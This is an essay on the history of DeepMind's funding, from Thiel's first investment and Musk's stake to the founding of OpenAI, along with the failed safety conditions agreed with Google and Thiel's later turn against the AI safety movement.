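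Shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg described in an online comment how he thought a safety-minded organisation should work. It would back several promising AGI teams, much as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. Researchers would develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible. The plan depends on noticing in time that a team is close to AGI, and it works much less well if a rival outside the organisation is just as close.

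Hassabis was less worried in 2010. Mallaby writes, in a passage that Millicosm quotes, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared the crowd's belief in a "singleton", a single project that builds superintelligence with no serious competitor. A team with nobody close behind it can slow down and check its work. Hassabis imagined elite scientists doing this together at a secluded research centre. He still held a version of the idea years later. According to the notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he favoured a "CERN for AI" for the last few years before AGI and placed himself "in the middle" on the risks. His belief was sincere as far as anyone can tell, though it also suited his aim of building AGI first.

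The founders don't seem to have opened with the dangers of AI when they asked for money. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that the business plan had two steps, first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. In accounts of the meetings with Thiel, the difficult subjects are the company's London base and its lack of a product. Thiel hardly needed a warning about AI, since he had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for five years.

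Safety was probably not why Thiel invested. He told the Oxford Union in January 2023 that the Singularity Institute he remembered had wanted faster progress and only "a little bit" of care, according to the transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). By then he had turned against the institute's ideas, which could have affected his memory, but he had said much the same about the singularity in 2010. His later behaviour is better evidence. An investor who wanted influence over a dangerous technology would have had more reason to invest at the end of 2012, when it was starting to work. Thiel instead lost enthusiasm for DeepMind because it had become expensive and popular.

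### Tallinn and Musk

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, became concerned about AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, and he later gave money to several organisations that work on it. His investment fund bought shares in DeepMind only in the Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn himself has corrected the common description of him and Thiel as DeepMind's original funders. His seat on the board from January 2012 probably gave him more influence than his shares did.

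Elon Musk met Hassabis through Founders Fund, when Nosek introduced them at a conference the firm held in 2012. Musk and Hassabis later discussed Musk's plan for a colony on Mars, and Hassabis said it would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk was speechless, according to a New York Times report retold in Benzinga's *Elon Musk called AI an existential risk for human civilization*, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. The Times dates this conversation to 2012, while Hagey dates it to 2013.

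Hassabis may have become more worried since the Summit, or he may have known what would interest Musk, as he had known that chess would interest Thiel. Either way, concern about the danger of AI now helped him attract an investor. Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he invested to "keep an eye on what's going on" and did not care about the return. His trust held 505,051 shares, according to Pulse. That was 3.1% of the company, worth about $18 million at a sale price of $600 million.

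Musk and Tallinn, the investors who worried most about the technology, owned about 4% of DeepMind between them and had very few of the votes. Thiel's fund owned more than a quarter. Musk and Tallinn's money helped keep the company going. Musk also bragged about his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind, an outcome Musk can't have wanted.

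### The charge of acceleration

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

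Altman helped to start OpenAI, so he is a good source for the last of these reasons, but he had no part in DeepMind's fundraising. He also had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who was telling the public that companies like Altman's would get everyone killed. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article, considers the possibility that he was trolling. But the point about DeepMind doesn't depend on Altman's word, because Yudkowsky has confirmed the introduction to Thiel.

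Hagey argues more fully in *The Optimist* that Thiel's money gave Yudkowsky a platform, that the Summit brought believers and investors together, and that the race Yudkowsky feared grew partly out of that circle. Metz is working on a related book about how Yudkowsky's followers influenced the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to correspondence published by Davis, a writer from Yudkowsky's community.

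The critics have two mechanisms in mind: practical help, such as introducing founders to a donor, and publicity. People who hear that a machine might take over the world also hear that such a machine may be possible and would be extremely powerful. In *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter reasons that if Altman is right, every further warning adds to interest in building AGI. Practical help is much easier to check than publicity, and for DeepMind it consists of one introduction and its consequences.

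Yudkowsky has criticized OpenAI far more harshly than his own part in DeepMind's funding. He wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and said on a 2023 podcast that he had cried alone at night after its creation. He has been fairly kind about Hassabis, calling him "more clueful than many", though he doubted that Hassabis could stop Google's chief executive from pushing an AGI too far.

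Yudkowsky has also said that throughout his career he would have built AGI before anyone else if he could, and that this looked more hopeful in 2010 than in 2020. The introduction makes more sense given that he wasn't yet trying to stop everyone from building AGI, and that Legg was one of the few people in the field who took the danger seriously.

### Would it have happened anyway?

DeepMind was unlikely to find funding elsewhere in 2010, though its defenders can argue that it would have. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis as later saying that finding the first funding was "very hard". Apart from Thiel, the only committed backer in sight was David Gammon, whose money might have paid for a handful of researchers. By the end of 2012, though, AlexNet had made investors and technology companies much keener on AI, and two founders with Hassabis's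 and Legg's credentials could probably have raised a proper round.

On this reasoning, Thiel's cheque gave DeepMind a head start of about two years, which the founders used to hire a team and build the Atari program. The estimate is too low if, without the money, they would have given up and gone back to university research. That is possible, since Legg had initially preferred the academic route.

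Another reply is that AGI research would have come without DeepMind, because whoever succeeds can make so much money. A commenter in the *Toxoplasma* discussion says that market forces would have produced it "sooner or later", and that it was better to have somebody warning people even if the warnings sped things up. The technical history gives this some support and makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT depended on Thiel's investment. AlexNet came from Toronto, and the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, came in 2017 from Google researchers outside DeepMind. DeepMind also underestimated how far language models would improve with size and fell behind for a while around 2019, according to Millicosm.

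But whether AGI arrives sooner or later matters, because people who study how to control AI need time. An event that brings AGI forward by even a year leaves them with a year less. DeepMind's successes with games also persuaded many researchers and investors that AGI was reasonable to work on. Nobody has a good way to measure that effect, and it could easily be larger than the effect of any particular invention.

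Some people on LessWrong argue more boldly that if Yudkowsky had influenced nobody, the leading AI laboratories might have grown up inside hedge funds or large technology companies whose leaders never thought about the danger. DeepMind's founders had at least thought about it. But DeepMind itself belonged to a large technology company, Google, within three years of the first investment, so its founders' views mattered only as far as Google let them.

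### From Thiel's cheque to OpenAI

The most serious charge against the investment is that it led to OpenAI, which Altman, Musk and others launched in December 2015. Several things had to happen in between, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

There is good evidence that Founders Fund's money got DeepMind started and that the fund's conference brought Musk and Hassabis together. Musk already knew Thiel and Nosek from PayPal, so he might have heard of DeepMind anyway, but probably later and with less chance to buy shares.

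Musk's part in the sale to Google is less certain. His boast to Page may have drawn Google's attention, but Google was already buying AI talent, including Hinton's small company in 2013, and Facebook wanted DeepMind too. One of the big companies would probably have bought DeepMind even if Musk had said nothing.

There is strong evidence for the last step, that DeepMind's sale to Google led to OpenAI. Musk was still bitter a year after his own bid for DeepMind failed. He had also quarrelled with Page at a party, where Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That email came out in the lawsuit between the two men, and Hassabis came up repeatedly at the trial, though only peripherally, according to Sherwood News' *Demis Hassabis,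 Google DeepMind's CEO and founder*.

Google had its own AI laboratory before it bought DeepMind, so Musk and Altman might have feared Google regardless. Still, they founded OpenAI largely in response to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Thiel also had a more direct connection to OpenAI, which named him among its first backers.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. Millicosm is unconvinced, and points out that much of Mallaby's own evidence shows Altman and Musk starting the race for personal reasons. The investment probably did harm safety in this respect. It helped create the first serious AGI company and gave Musk a close look at it, then a grievance when he failed to buy it. Hassabis had hoped for a single careful project, but OpenAI ended that hope, and he later became an early investor in Anthropic, another competitor.

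### What became of the safety conditions

Any influence the founders kept over how Google used their work may have offset some of this harm. When they sold DeepMind in 2014, they reportedly got Google to promise an independent ethics board and a ban on military use.

The board held one informal meeting, at SpaceX in 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there and then both backed OpenAI. Mallaby writes that they "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders with enough standing to restrain Google, but the people they invited were also rich enough to fund a competitor. Google effectively abandoned the board afterwards.

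DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence. Suleyman pushed hardest for outside oversight, but in Millicosm's view he lacked the political skill to get it. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Hassabis has since said that he decided to put the energy from a "trustless negotiation" into building real trust with Google, and that "safety isn't about governance structures". He may be right that a board can't make a company careful if its leaders don't want to be, but trust alone would give DeepMind nothing to enforce if Google changed its mind.

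Google changed its position on military work. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance, and in the same year Hassabis signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the contract. He had organised a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose it, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. He had also sent Hassabis a proposal for a review body. Hassabis referred him to two policy staff who, according to Turner, did nothing with the proposal until Google had signed. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles haven't changed, which is hard to reconcile with the post he co-wrote. Hassabis may have opposed the contract in private,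 but there is no public sign that he did.

In 2026 Hassabis also proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do if a test showed a model was dangerous. Hassabis was at least proposing a form of outside oversight, which he had failed to get from Google.

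On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the laboratory and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the reorganisation to staff. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over operations, including the development of Google's Gemini models. *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (BSS, 2026) quotes Hassabis as feeling that AGI is "close at hand" and wanting time to "help influence what is to come". Dean left Google in the same reshuffle, so both executives Turner had appealed to gave up their posts.

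Hassabis may have more influence on governments in his new job, but he has less direct control over what DeepMind builds and releases. That control was the main safeguard left from 2014. He was not a believer in the singularity in 2010, but Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that he now says humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

### Thiel turns against the safety movement

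Thiel's views moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's. In his 2023 Oxford talk he said that by 2015 the institute's people no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward, and that they had gone from transhumanism to something "Luddite". He said they had given up, and as proof he read out Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which says humanity won't solve the problem of controlling AI.

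But he doesn't think the safety movement's fears are silly. In an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said a company that promises to be ethical and then cuts corners was more plausible than one that keeps its word. He disliked effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, but thought they were "winning the arguments". He objected to their remedy of global control over computing power, which sounded "even worse" to him than the danger it was supposed to prevent.

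By September 2025 Thiel was putting this in religious terms. He said in a private lecture that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* pointed out that Thiel had helped to launch Yudkowsky's career. Thiel's 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe is slightly gentler. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the essay treats AI safety researchers as unwitting helpers, who campaign for treaties and regulators that a future world tyrant could take over.

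*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the economic argument underlying the theology as follows. Without growth, people fight over a fixed amount of wealth. AI looks like the only source of rapid growth in the near future, so the world should accept more risk from AI than the safety movement would allow. Lichtenberg observes that this view suits Thiel's investments very well. But Thiel was already arguing in 2009, before he owned any of DeepMind, that the economy depended on the singularity.
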